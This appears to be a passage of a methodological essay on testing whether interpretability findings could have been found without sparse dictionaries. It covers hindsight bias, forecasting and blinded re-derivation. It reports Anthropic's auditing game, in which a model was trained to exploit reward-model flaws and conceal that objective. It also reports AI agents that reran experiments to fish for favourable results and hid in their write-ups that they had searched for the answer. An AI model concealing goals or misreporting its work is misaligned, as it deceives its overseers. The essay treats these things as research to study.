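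Warning people about hindsight didn't help in Mandel's study. Patent lawyer Peter Zura adds in his blog summary, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), that people who called the invention obvious were more confident if they already knew about it. So a critic's confidence that a finding was easy to guess is poor evidence that it was.

Lunney and Johnson doubt that this is a bias. They point out that Mandel asked the uninformed group whether *a* solution would be obvious, and the informed group whether *this* solution was. They also argue that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is for an expert, so knowing the solution may correct an error instead of introducing one.

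Lunney and Johnson tested this with an inexpensive toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. Of the people who knew only the problem, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who saw the real design. Another fifty people saw four designs and were told that one had worked, but not which one, and 38% of them called the real one obvious. A further fifty wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four designs, and 58% of them called the real one obvious. Lunney and Johnson conclude that working on the problem brought people closer to an expert's view.

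That is a lot to infer from groups of this size, especially as the answers for the other designs were erratic. For the design listed last, the share rose from 6% to 48% when people wrote down their own ideas first. But the objection is reasonable and also applies to dictionaries. A journalist's surprise at a finding doesn't show that specialists would have been surprised, so the useful evidence is what specialists expected before they knew about it.

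### Could and would

The European Patent Office (EPO) guards against hindsight with a test that *Chapter VII* of its examination guidelines calls the "could-would approach". An examiner starts from the closest earlier technology and a technical problem, then asks whether anything in earlier work would have prompted a skilled person to change that technology in a way that leads to the invention. The invention is obvious only if the skilled person had a reason, even an implicit one, to make the change before the date of the patent application. Being able to make it isn't enough. The EPO's *D. Inventive step*, on the decisions of its boards of appeal, describes that reason as an expectation of solving the problem or gaining some advantage.

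To apply this to a probe, suppose a critic reads that a model computes the final digit of a sum separately, then trains a probe that detects that digit. The earlier technology is the ordinary probe, and the problem is to explain how the model adds. The critic has shown that a skilled researcher could have trained this probe. To show that one would have, the critic needs a reason, available before the finding, to choose the final digit as the label. It would be enough if the model had shown a pattern of mistakes in which the final digit was right and the others were wrong.

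Under the EPO's guidelines, an invention is also obvious if the problem leads a skilled person to it through a series of obvious steps. A researcher might first train probes for the rough size of the total, notice that they don't explain how the model gets exact answers, and then train probes for individual digits. If each step would have seemed natural at the time, the critic has a good case that the mechanism was obvious, even though no single earlier paper suggested it.

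The wording of a problem can give away the answer. The question "How does the model get the last digit right?" already contains most of the answer. Lunney and Johnson describe how the US Supreme Court made this mistake in a 1966 case about a plow, even though the same opinion warned against hindsight. The court reasoned that anyone who knew that the plow's shank should flex along its whole length would immediately have seen how to arrange the parts. But when the inventor made the plow, no one knew all the reasons his arrangement worked better, and his lawyer first proposed the flexing theory during the lawsuit.

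The question marks in DeepMind's data are a harder case. Anyone training a detector has a reason to look for superficial differences between the two sets of examples, but that reason doesn't point to punctuation in particular. Whether a skilled team *would* have noticed the question marks depends on how long it would have kept looking, and the test doesn't specify how long to assume.

Asking for a reason also doesn't remove hindsight, because someone who knows the answer will more easily see a reason in earlier work. American courts used a similar test, based on whether earlier work suggested the invention, and Mandel found that it didn't appear to solve the problem. *The Road Not Taken*, a study of accepted and rejected patent applications, proposes that evaluators overlook how plausible the alternatives once seemed. On that theory, evaluators are most likely to call an invention obvious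 in hindsight when its inventors have moved into an area they know less well. If the same holds for interpretability, people will misjudge the strangest mechanisms most.

### Putting a number on surprise

A forecast made beforehand avoids most of this. It also lets us measure surprise in bits with the same formula as for learning a known answer, $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p is now the forecast probability of what turned out to be true. A forecast of 50% gives 1 bit and a forecast of 2% gives 5.6 bits. Forecasters who want to keep their average surprise low have a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true expects 0.72 bits of surprise if they report 20%, but 1.15 bits if they report 2%.

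The score depends heavily on how much detail the claim contains. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance that a model adds along parallel paths and, if it does, a 5% chance that one path estimates the total and another computes the final digit. The full claim then has a probability of 2%, which is 5.6 bits of surprise. The parallel paths account for 1.3 of those bits, and what the paths do accounts for the other 4.3. Almost any finding will look surprising if its discoverers describe it precisely enough, so forecasters should see rival explanations worded in similar detail.

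Averages can also mislead. Suppose four experts gave a finding a 1% probability and a fifth gave it 50%. Their average surprise is 5.5 bits, but the fifth expert's is only 1 bit. The fifth expert matters most for judging whether the field would have found the mechanism, because one person with the right idea and a probe could have tested it. Reports should therefore include the highest forecast as well as the average.

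A low surprise score doesn't show that anyone would have proposed the hypothesis, because respondents read it in the question. It is better to ask experts for their own explanations first, then show them a list that mixes the finding with plausible alternatives in random order. Lunney and Johnson used a similar sequence in their last experiment, but showed the designs in a fixed order.

### What to record before anyone knows the result

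In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) propose routinely collecting forecasts of research results. They observe that scientists often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what people believed before the study. DellaVigna has also remarked that when people call a result unsurprising, someone would usually have called the opposite result unsurprising too.

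The proposal led to a public forecasting platform for social science. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Forecasters with expertise in a study's field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were slightly less accurate.

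That is encouraging, but forecasts are harder to use in interpretability. Those projects averaged more than 500 forecasts each, and far fewer people could sensibly forecast the internal steps of a language model. Forecasting the size of an effect is also easier than forecasting a mechanism, because the researchers have already decided what to measure. And specialists in a small field may have heard about the result before anyone asks them to forecast it.

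A sealed list of explanations from the simpler method comes closer to testing what critics claim. Before anyone looks at the dictionary, a researcher uses probes, prompts or a data search for a fixed time and writes down a ranked list of explanations. Someone then publishes a hash of the file, a short string that would almost certainly change if the file did. When the researcher later releases the list, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), a study of how dictionaries behave under different training settings, includes hashes of its data for this kind of check.

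If the dictionary then leads to a mechanism that was seventh on the list, the simpler method would have needed about seven tests to find it. If the mechanism isn't on a list of forty, the simpler method would have needed more than forty tests, at least for that researcher with that amount of time. Defenders of dictionaries have an incentive to write a poor list, so critics should write it, provided they haven't seen the dictionary's output.

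Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. In the comparison of two Gemini versions, one method reported more tables and the other reported more pipe and hyphen characters, and people could reasonably disagree about whether those are the same finding. A vague list will match almost anything. Researchers can check for this by mixing the real findings with invented ones and asking a judge which appear on the list. If the judge matches three out of ten real findings and three out of ten invented ones, the matches mean very little.

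The dictionary's users should keep a full list of their own candidates, including those that failed. Suppose a dictionary suggests fifty hypotheses, each with an independent 2% chance of being true, and one turns out to be right. On its own, that hypothesis is worth 5.6 bits of surprise. But the chance that at least one of the fifty would be right is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

which is worth only 0.7 bits. The mechanism may still have been hard to guess. What the full list changes is how impressed we should be that the dictionary produced a hit, and how much work it took to check the other 49.

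Without such a list, a reader sees only the hypothesis that survived. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known") for presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. A team that wants credit for a discovery faces the opposite temptation, to present something it half expected as a surprise. A dated note of the team's expectations guards against both. It would also have shown how firmly the rhyme researchers expected improvisation.

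### Registering a search

Pre-registration means writing down the plan of a study, with a verifiable date, before seeing the results. Brian Nosek and his co-authors argued in 2018 that it lets readers distinguish predictions from explanations that researchers produced afterwards. One objection is that exploratory work, such as searching a dictionary of features, has no hypothesis to register.

The objection is right about the hypothesis, but researchers can still register the search. A team that wants to know how a model decides to refuse a request could specify the following before it starts:

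- the model, the dictionary and 200 prompts
- a rule for choosing which latents to read, such as the fifty that differ most between refusals and ordinary answers
- a budget of two weeks of one researcher's time, with the search stopping at the end whether or not it has found anything
- the intervention that will test each candidate, the size of effect that counts as success, and a set of fresh prompts for the test

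The stopping rule is easy to overlook. A team that keeps searching until it finds something interesting will always finish with a finding, and it may not report whether the search took two days or two years. Without that information, nobody can compare the team's method with a low-effort alternative, because nobody knows how much time to allow the alternative.

Researchers can still change their minds after registering a prediction. *HiPACE* (2026) concerns feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to respond because a latent for a more specific one has taken over. The researchers had registered a measure of absorption, but its correlation was 0.41 in the wrong direction. They traced this to the size of the groups of related concepts they were comparing. They then developed a different measure on one part of the data and finalized the whole procedure before scoring the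 rest. They report the original measure as a failed prediction, so readers can see which part was exploration and which was a test.

A log serves a similar purpose when a plan changes several times. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models' representations relate, records when the researchers froze each plan and why they amended it. They froze the plans for three families of models before downloading the weights, and file creation times confirm that they made some predictions before computing the scores. They also disclose that their code passed only four of its six initial checks.

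Registration proves when somebody wrote a plan, but not what they already knew. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, is in a public registry with a statement of foreknowledge, which discloses that the researchers had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks but hadn't yet done the registered analysis. A team searching a dictionary could make the same kind of disclosure about latents it had already read. A dishonest team could still search first and register afterwards, and the registry couldn't detect this.

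Much of what is useful in exploration comes from following something odd that nobody planned for, as the researchers did with the latents for "the". A team that refused to leave its pre-registered plan would miss such things. It makes more sense to follow the oddity, record when and why, and then test it on data that nobody has looked at. Pre-registration also takes time, and it probably isn't worth doing for a quick look at a dataset.

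### What interpretability researchers have recorded so far

The best-known forecast about dictionaries came from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, who published ten predictions on May 5, 2024 about what Anthropic's next dictionary paper would contain. That paper, on the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his probabilities. The table adds his verdicts and the surprise in bits.

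| Prediction, in brief | Probability | In the paper? | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check whether the texts that activate latents make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Steering with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes | 0.07 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning through the dictionary that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.32 |
| The dictionary removes abilities that its training data didn't cover | 20% | No | 0.32 |
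| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that its training data covered | 25% | No | 0.42 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that its training data didn't cover | 5% | No | 0.07 |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their poor reconstruction | 15% | No | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the latents | 10% | No | 0.15 |
| Editing behaviors chosen without looking at the latents first | 5% | No | 0.07 |

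All the predictions Casper considered more likely than not came true, and none of the others did. He gave the paper $1-p$ points for each prediction that came true and $-p$ for each that didn't, where $p$ is the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. This total equals the number of predictions that came true minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74. If the predictions were independent, the count would typically differ from the expected number by about one, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary.

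His total doesn't measure surprise. Suppose the paper had left out the inspection of texts, which he gave 99%, and had instead fixed a new bug, which he gave 5%. Three predictions would still have come true and his total would still have been −0.74, but his surprise would have been about 12.9 bits instead of 2.0. His probabilities implied an average surprise of about 5 bits, so the real paper surprised him less than he should have expected.

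This was a good use of forecasting because it recorded what an informed critic expected the work to show before hindsight could affect his judgment. But Casper judged the results himself, and some of the predictions left room for interpretation. For instance, he counted the paper's search for safety-relevant latents as a demonstration of a useful task. More importantly for re-derivation, all ten predictions were about kinds of experiment, not what the latents would represent or how the model would compute something, so we can't use them to judge whether any mechanism in the paper was unexpected.

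The Manifold market was on whether researchers would accomplish at least eight of the ten within about a year, using a reasonably capable model. Its creator presumed that they had not and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case. The market resolved to no in June 2025.

A survey about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations, came closer to measuring whether a particular finding was expected. Owain Evans, one of the phenomenon's discoverers, told 80,000 Hours that the team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without telling them that the team already had it. The respondents didn't expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, describes them as experts who found the result highly unexpected.

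The finding was about behavior and didn't require a dictionary. But the survey shows that researchers can collect forecasts after getting a result but before publishing it, so they don't have to guess in advance which results will be worth forecasting. An interpretability team could collect forecasts from critics in the weeks before a paper comes out, while they still don't know the result.

Pre-registered studies of dictionaries are recent and few. The clearest result comes from *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), on Google's model Gemma. Holonomy is roughly how much a direction has turned after being carried around a closed loop. The researchers set out to support the idea that planes associated with active latents have more holonomy, but found that they have less. They had fixed the hypotheses, the analysis and the smallest difference that would count before looking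 at the measurements, and they ran the analysis once.

They argue that this makes the result trustworthy. It does make it unlikely that they steered the analysis toward the answer they got, although the measurement could still be wrong. The reversal also shows that they predicted something else, but they gave no probability, so we can't tell how surprised they were. If they had given their hypothesis 60%, the reversal would have carried little more than one bit of surprise.

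Registration also makes inconclusive results visible. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how automated systems grade explanations of neurons and latents, set its decision rules first and added the outcomes later without editing the rules. It recorded one outcome as "not shown" and another as "not resolved". The registration file was to be released with the code, and until it is, readers have to trust that the rules came first.

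These studies registered measurements and comparisons, mostly after forming a hypothesis. None of them appears to have sealed guesses from a method that needs few resources before inspecting a dictionary, or to have asked outside experts for probabilities on a mechanism. For the findings that critics have re-derived, the main evidence of what people expected is therefore what they happened to write at the time.

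## How to run a blinded re-derivation

To test whether a simpler method would have found something, researchers can give it to people who don't know the answer. This is more direct than consulting forecasts and old papers, which show what people expected before a finding. The closest anyone has come to such a test is the auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, in which teams searched for an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model.

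### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe how a "red team" prepared the model. Companies train chatbots partly by having a second AI system, the reward model, score their answers. The red team invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented the flaws as established facts, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five too, along with new flaws it read about in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favor. The red team also trained it to keep this objective secret.

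Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had changed it. Their task was to look for concerning behavior, explain one odd habit, and list any others with the same cause. To succeed, they had to trace the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the flaws. The hours in the table are the time a team took to discover that the model had these beliefs.

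| Team | Access | Result | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, dictionaries | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no dictionaries | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The training data included 4.5 million text sequences. One in 10,000 came from the made-up documents, and anyone who found one of those documents had nearly solved the game.

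Team 1 was a single researcher in New York, who finished before most colleagues in California were awake. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active on the final period. After going through almost 200 latents, the researcher found one for which the texts that activated it most were the incriminating documents. Team 2 first listed the model's odd behaviors, then took a longer route through related latents. Team 3 used prompts designed to elicit information the model normally withheld and noticed that the responses kept mentioning reward models. The team was about to search the data for that phrase when an accidental clue led it to the documents slightly sooner than the search would have.

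Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviors. It could have found them without the data by asking the model about the fictional study that had catalogued these flaws, but it never learned of the study.

### How much hindsight was in the semantic search?

At first, Marks and colleagues thought the dictionary had exposed hidden knowledge in the model. Later they used the winning sentence as a query in a semantic search of the training data, with a small open-source model to compare meanings. An incriminating document ranked 20th in the results. The search never used the audited model, so it can't have revealed that model's hidden knowledge. The dictionary, too, may have only matched one text about badly behaved AI with another.

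This re-derivation contains less hindsight than most, because the researcher wrote the query before knowing the answer. Someone reading sequences at random would read about 10,000 before finding an incriminating one. Searching with this query reduced that to 20, a factor of 500, or about 9 bits.

Hindsight affected Marks and colleagues' choice of method. They survey eight techniques, five of which need no dictionary. If a blinded team were equally likely to start with any of the five, knowing which one works would give it 2.3 bits of information. This is probably too high, since people who have the training data will soon think of searching it.

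The choice of query matters more. They reused a sentence that had already worked, and the researcher had tried at least one other input before it. Other people would have written different queries. If a blinded searcher tried ten queries and read the first 20 results of each, at a minute per document, the search would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even with several hours lost on other methods, the total would be close to the 10 researcher-hours that Team 3 needed. So semantic search would quite likely have worked for a blinded team, provided that at least one in ten queries written by blinded people works as well as this one.

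Nobody has measured that share, but the game's organizers could estimate it if they kept the logs. They could take every input the teams typed into any tool before learning the answer, run each as a search, and count how many bring up an incriminating document in the first 20 results. Marks and colleagues tried a wider range of queries, but they weren't blinded.

The dictionary had an advantage on some of those queries. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a model that adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. Semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. But the latents active while the model writes the recipe include one about flaws in reward models, along with the expected cooking latents. The researchers also turned such latents up and down and confirmed that they contribute to the model adding chocolate.

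Hindsight helped the dictionary here. The researchers knew which latent they hoped to see. They also used a dictionary trained on a different mix of text from the dictionaries in the game, after finding that this mix gave better latents for the hidden objective. The recipe was also a poor search query. An investigator who noticed the chocolate could have searched for a description of the habit instead, and descriptions such as "recommending popular movies" often brought up the documents.

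The dictionary would probably still succeed if the researchers were blinded. For two other odd answers, one about wedding rings and one containing a poem, the relevant latent ranked 18th and 51st out of about a million. A researcher willing to read almost 200 latents would have reached it. We don't know whether a blinded team with a good search tool would have needed the dictionary.

### Why four teams settle little

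The three winning teams in the game all won by finding the documents. This is better evidence that access to training data mattered than the failure of Team 4, the only team without it. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, it would have been Team 4 a quarter of the time. Team 4 also lacked the model's weights and consisted of people from outside Anthropic.

The game shows even less about dictionaries, because every team with the data succeeded, with or without a dictionary. Their results differed only in speed, and Team 3 finished second of the three. If dictionaries made no difference, it would have been equally likely to finish first, second or third.

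The organizers had planned the first two teams as a single team with dictionaries, and split it only after one member solved the game in 90 minutes. They put that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. Team 1 was therefore formed because one of its members had already succeeded, and its time is the fastest individual time from a larger group.

Marks and colleagues caution against strong conclusions and call for more blinded experiments. Suppose someone ran a larger one, with ten investigators who have a dictionary and ten who don't, and that eight of the first group succeed but only two of the second. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance, given that ten of the twenty succeeded. The probability that eight or more of the ten successes fall in the dictionary group is

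$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{2{,}126}{184{,}756} \approx 0.012$$

Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.02, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real difference. They wouldn't accept the p-value of 0.18 that seven successes against three would give.

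Twenty investigators are therefore close to the minimum. Even if the true success rates were 80% and 20%, an experiment of this size would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 64% of the time. A smaller but still important difference, 60% versus 30%, would take roughly 42 investigators in each group to have an 80% chance of detection. At ten hours each, that is 840 hours of skilled work on one finding.

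### A design for a finding that nobody planted

An auditing game has a known answer because someone planted it. To re-derive a natural finding, the organizers have to get the answer from the team that discovered it, and they have to act before the answer becomes public. Suppose the researchers who found rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku had waited two months before publishing. They could have used the time like this:

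1. They seal a dated statement of the result.
2. They write a neutral brief that names only the model and the behavior.
3. They add decoy briefs about behaviors where they know of nothing to find.
4. They randomly assign investigators to an arm with the dictionary or an arm without it. Both arms get all the other tools.
5. They give both arms the same budget.
6. Judges who don't know which arm wrote a report compare it with the sealed statement.

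**The sealed statement** stops the organizers from changing what counts as a match after they read the reports. It fails if its wording is too loose or too strict. "The model plans ahead" would match nearly any thoughtful report, so both arms would score very well. A statement that required "rabbit", "habit" and the newline would exclude a report of the same mechanism in a different poem, so both arms would score badly. The organizers could instead divide the result into claims and score each one. For example, the claims could be that the model represents a rhyme word before it starts the line, that it does so at the newline, and that this word influences the middle of the line. If two judges often disagree about the same report, the claims are still too vague.

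**The brief** might read, "Explain how this model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet." It fails if it gives away part of the answer, for example by asking how the model *prepares* the second line. The auditing game's instructions gave away a little by mentioning "potentially concerning" behavior, a phrase the fastest researcher typed into the model. This made the game easier, but it didn't favor any team because they all had the same instructions. The red team avoided another hint by not telling the teams that it would measure their time to a key discovery, since they would then have known that there was one.

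The organizers can test a brief by showing it to twenty other people who have no access to the model and asking them to guess the mechanism. If eight of them describe planning, the result was easy to guess or the brief suggests it, and the investigators' success will show little about their tools. Even a neutral brief tells investigators which behavior to study, so this design doesn't test whether they would have chosen to study rhymes on their own.

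**Decoy briefs** keep investigators from assuming that there is something to find, and show how often people give the sealed answer regardless of the evidence. A decoy might ask how the model finishes a familiar proverb. If four out of ten investigators report planning in the couplets, but three out of ten also report it in the proverbs, most of the apparent successes could be due to planning being a fashionable explanation. Decoys fail if investigators can recognize them, so the organizers should ask each person afterwards which briefs they thought were real. Nobody fully understands how a model completes a proverb, so an investigator may discover something true about it. The judges should therefore count only matches with the sealed statement, and shouldn't treat every other claim about a decoy as a mistake.

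Decoys have been used before in tests with planted behaviors. In a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran later in 2025, the red team prepared five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed. Including harmless models made it possible to see that the blue team couldn't reliably tell them apart from the underperforming ones.

Random assignment keeps the best investigators from choosing their favorite tool, but with small groups it can still produce arms of unequal skill. If three of twenty volunteers are exceptionally good, all three will land in the same arm about 21% of the time. The organizers can reduce this risk by giving everyone a short practice task, pairing people with similar scores and randomizing within each pair. People may also not use the tool they are given. Team 3, for example, had the model's weights but only talked to the model. If half of the dictionary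 arm never opens the dictionary, the experiment will understate what a dictionary can do, but dropping those people from the analysis would undo the randomization. It is better to count everyone in their assigned arm and report how many used the tool.

**The budget** has to cover preparation as well as the investigation. In the auditing game, the first two teams could train dictionaries in advance, and that time wasn't counted. With the same preparation time and computing, Team 3 might have built a semantic index of the training data. The choice of deadline can also decide the result. After five hours, only the researcher from New York had succeeded. After eight hours Team 3 had too, and after twelve hours all three teams had. If the ranking of the arms changes with the deadline, the organizers should report the share of investigators who had succeeded at every point in time instead of choosing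 one deadline.

**Blind judging** is difficult because judges can tell from a report which method produced it. Any report that mentions a latent comes from the dictionary arm. Someone who plays no other part in the study could rewrite each report as a plain description of the mechanism and the evidence for it. The judges should then guess which arm each report came from. If they are right for 18 of 20 reports, the blinding has failed, and any difference in scores might reflect their opinion of dictionaries.

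The organizers also need to know whether the simpler tools can detect the mechanism. Before the experiment starts, someone who knows the answer should try to confirm it with those tools. If even this person fails, the blinded investigators' failure won't show that the search was the hard part. This person must not then choose the tools for the arm without the dictionary, because hindsight would influence the choice. The organizers should fix both sets of tools before this check, ideally with advice from critics of dictionaries who don't know the result.

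### When the investigators are AI models

AI agents could supply those 840 hours of work far more easily than people could, but repeated runs of one model are less informative than attempts by the same number of people. Eight successes in ten runs indicate how reliably that model finds the answer, but another model might fail every time. An experiment should therefore use several different models and report the results for each.

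A more serious problem is leakage, which happens when the answer reaches an investigator by a route other than the tools under test. For instance, a language model's training data may have included the answer. The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem in October 2026, when it tested whether AI agents could match a recent human invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), each agent had to devise a new way to train models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. The agents had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

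Two of the models had never seen the paper on SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5's method didn't help. Newer models came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It also searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but its write-up didn't mention the technique. A judge who read only the write-up would have counted this as an independent re-derivation.

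We can't infer from Astra's lead exactly how much knowing the answer helps, because Astra is also a newer model and may be better at research. A cleaner test is to give the same model the task with and without the paper. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model matched the original result, even when it had memorized the paper or could read it. So a re-derivation can fail even when the investigator knows the answer, if the work is difficult enough. This is another reason to run the check with an informed researcher first.

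The agents' reports were unreliable in other ways too. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing. If agents take part in a blinded re-derivation, the judges will need the full logs, and somebody should repeat the decisive experiment.

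It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorized a finding. The forum post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper from December 2025, but a commenter noticed that the model came out in October. A memorization test can evidently mistake something else for recall, possibly a good guess. That is a serious mistake in a re-derivation, because the experiment is meant to count good guesses. Dates are more reliable, because a model that finished training before anyone wrote down the finding can't have memorized it.

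This makes rhyme planning almost useless as a test for today's agents, which have probably read about it many times. A model from before March 2025 wouldn't know about it, but would be a much weaker investigator. Strong agents are ignorant of a finding only before it becomes public and for some months afterwards. Mathematicians deliberately used that period for First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, by keeping ten research problems unpublished so that no model could have trained on them. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), its agent Aletheia solved six in the week allowed. Interpretability researchers could pool their unpublished findings in a similar way.

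Leakage can also affect only one arm. If the language model that labels a dictionary's latents was trained on text about rhyme planning, it may label a latent "planned rhyme word" when an earlier model would have labeled it "words ending in -it". The dictionary arm would then receive the answer through the label, even if the investigators had never heard of rhyme planning. The organizers should use labels from before the discovery, or give investigators only the texts that activate each latent.

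### The dispute over Google's co-scientist

One disputed case involves Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose research hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces build the shell of a virus but lack the tail they need to enter a new cell. The team discovered that the pieces take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species. Before publishing this, Penadés asked Co-Scientist how the pieces spread. Within two days it returned five explanations, and its top-ranked one matched the team's.

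Google DeepMind reports that only the lab knew the result, and that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system proposed the explanation independently.

But according to a New Scientist account reposted by the forum user brianpeiris, Penadés's team published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the system received this paper. At the time, the team thought the pieces could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The team later learned that the pieces can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

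Both accounts can be true. The system had a large part of the result, but apparently not the result itself. Whether this spoils the test depends on the question. If we want to know whether Co-Scientist could have saved the lab years of work, the 2023 paper is a legitimate resource, because the lab had written it. The lab still believed in the limitation after writing the paper, and the system may have reached the right hypothesis through a lucky mistake, by overlooking that belief.

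The test is much weaker evidence that the system can find such an explanation without being pointed toward it, because people who knew the answer helped choose what the system read. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The system can search the literature, so it might have found the 2023 paper without the list, but it would have had to pick it out from thousands of others.

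A blinded re-derivation should therefore give both arms the same published clues, assembled by someone who doesn't know the result. The organizers could also repeat the runs without the most suggestive paper. If Co-Scientist still ranked the right explanation first, that would mostly settle the dispute. If it no longer mentioned tails, we would know that the paper had supplied the central idea. Either way, the result would cover only one question in one field, so it would be as limited as a result from one team in an auditing game.

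### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Organizers can use model organisms instead of waiting for an unpublished discovery, because the red team knows the answers and nobody else can have read about them. Most later blinded tests, including *AuditBench*, do this. But a planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one, or easier to find with one tool than another.

The auditing game had both problems, because the teams received documents that stated the key facts outright. If no training text had stated the objective, semantic search would have had nothing to find. A dictionary might also have done worse, since these documents probably helped it learn a latent for the objective, and researchers interpret latents by reading such texts. So we can't tell from the game which method's performance would drop more under realistic conditions.

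In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects attempts to find it. They used seven training methods to produce 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried several techniques for finding the quirk from a model's activations. In two of these techniques, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to work it out, and a second model that did know it graded the answer.

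How easy the same quirk was to find depended on how the researchers had planted it. For directly trained models, an activation oracle, like the one in the HARP comparison, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also made 96 models that picked up a quirk by imitating another model's answers. When the imitated model had been directly trained, the figure was 16.3%. It was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into a stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise.

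When the researchers repeated the training for the cake beliefs with the data in a different order, the results barely changed, so the differences weren't just noise. But the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk, the base model and the technique used to find the quirk. Diluting the training data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons with the oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. By contrast, Minder, Dumas and colleagues had earlier found that dilution reliably hid the behavior.

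This study used models with only about a billion parameters and simple quirks, so larger models could behave differently. It also leaves open whether realistic planting favors dictionaries or simpler methods. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse dictionaries but got little valid signal from them and left them out of their main results. The study does establish that the winner of a contest on one model organism could depend on how the red team trained it. Anyone comparing the two arms should therefore plant the same behavior in several ways and check whether the same arm keeps winning.

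For a planted behavior, investigators also have to say only what the model tends to do, and perhaps why, whereas for a mechanism such as rhyme planning they would have to identify a sequence of internal steps. A red team doesn't know how to plant a particular sequence in a large model, so model organisms are most useful as a rehearsal. The organizers can use them to find out whether the brief gives away the answer, whether the judges can guess which arm an answer came from, and how many hours people need. They can then save an unpublished finding, which they can use only once, for a procedure that works.

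## What the dated record shows about past findings

Researchers can no longer run a blinded test on most published findings, because anyone qualified to take part has already read the result. But the record of who published what, and when, can still show whether the hypothesis was already in print, whether researchers had tried a method that takes few resources on the same model and missed the mechanism, and whether another group found it independently.

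If the hypothesis appears in an earlier publication, someone thought of it without the dictionary. That doesn't mean anyone would have tested it, as the forum post about rhyming poems shows. If the hypothesis doesn't appear, we learn even less, because people rarely publish hunches they haven't followed up. A recorded failure with the simpler method is better evidence, because it shows what capable people did before they knew the answer. Researchers seldom publish such failures, but they did publish one for a network trained on the board game Othello.

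### The Othello probes

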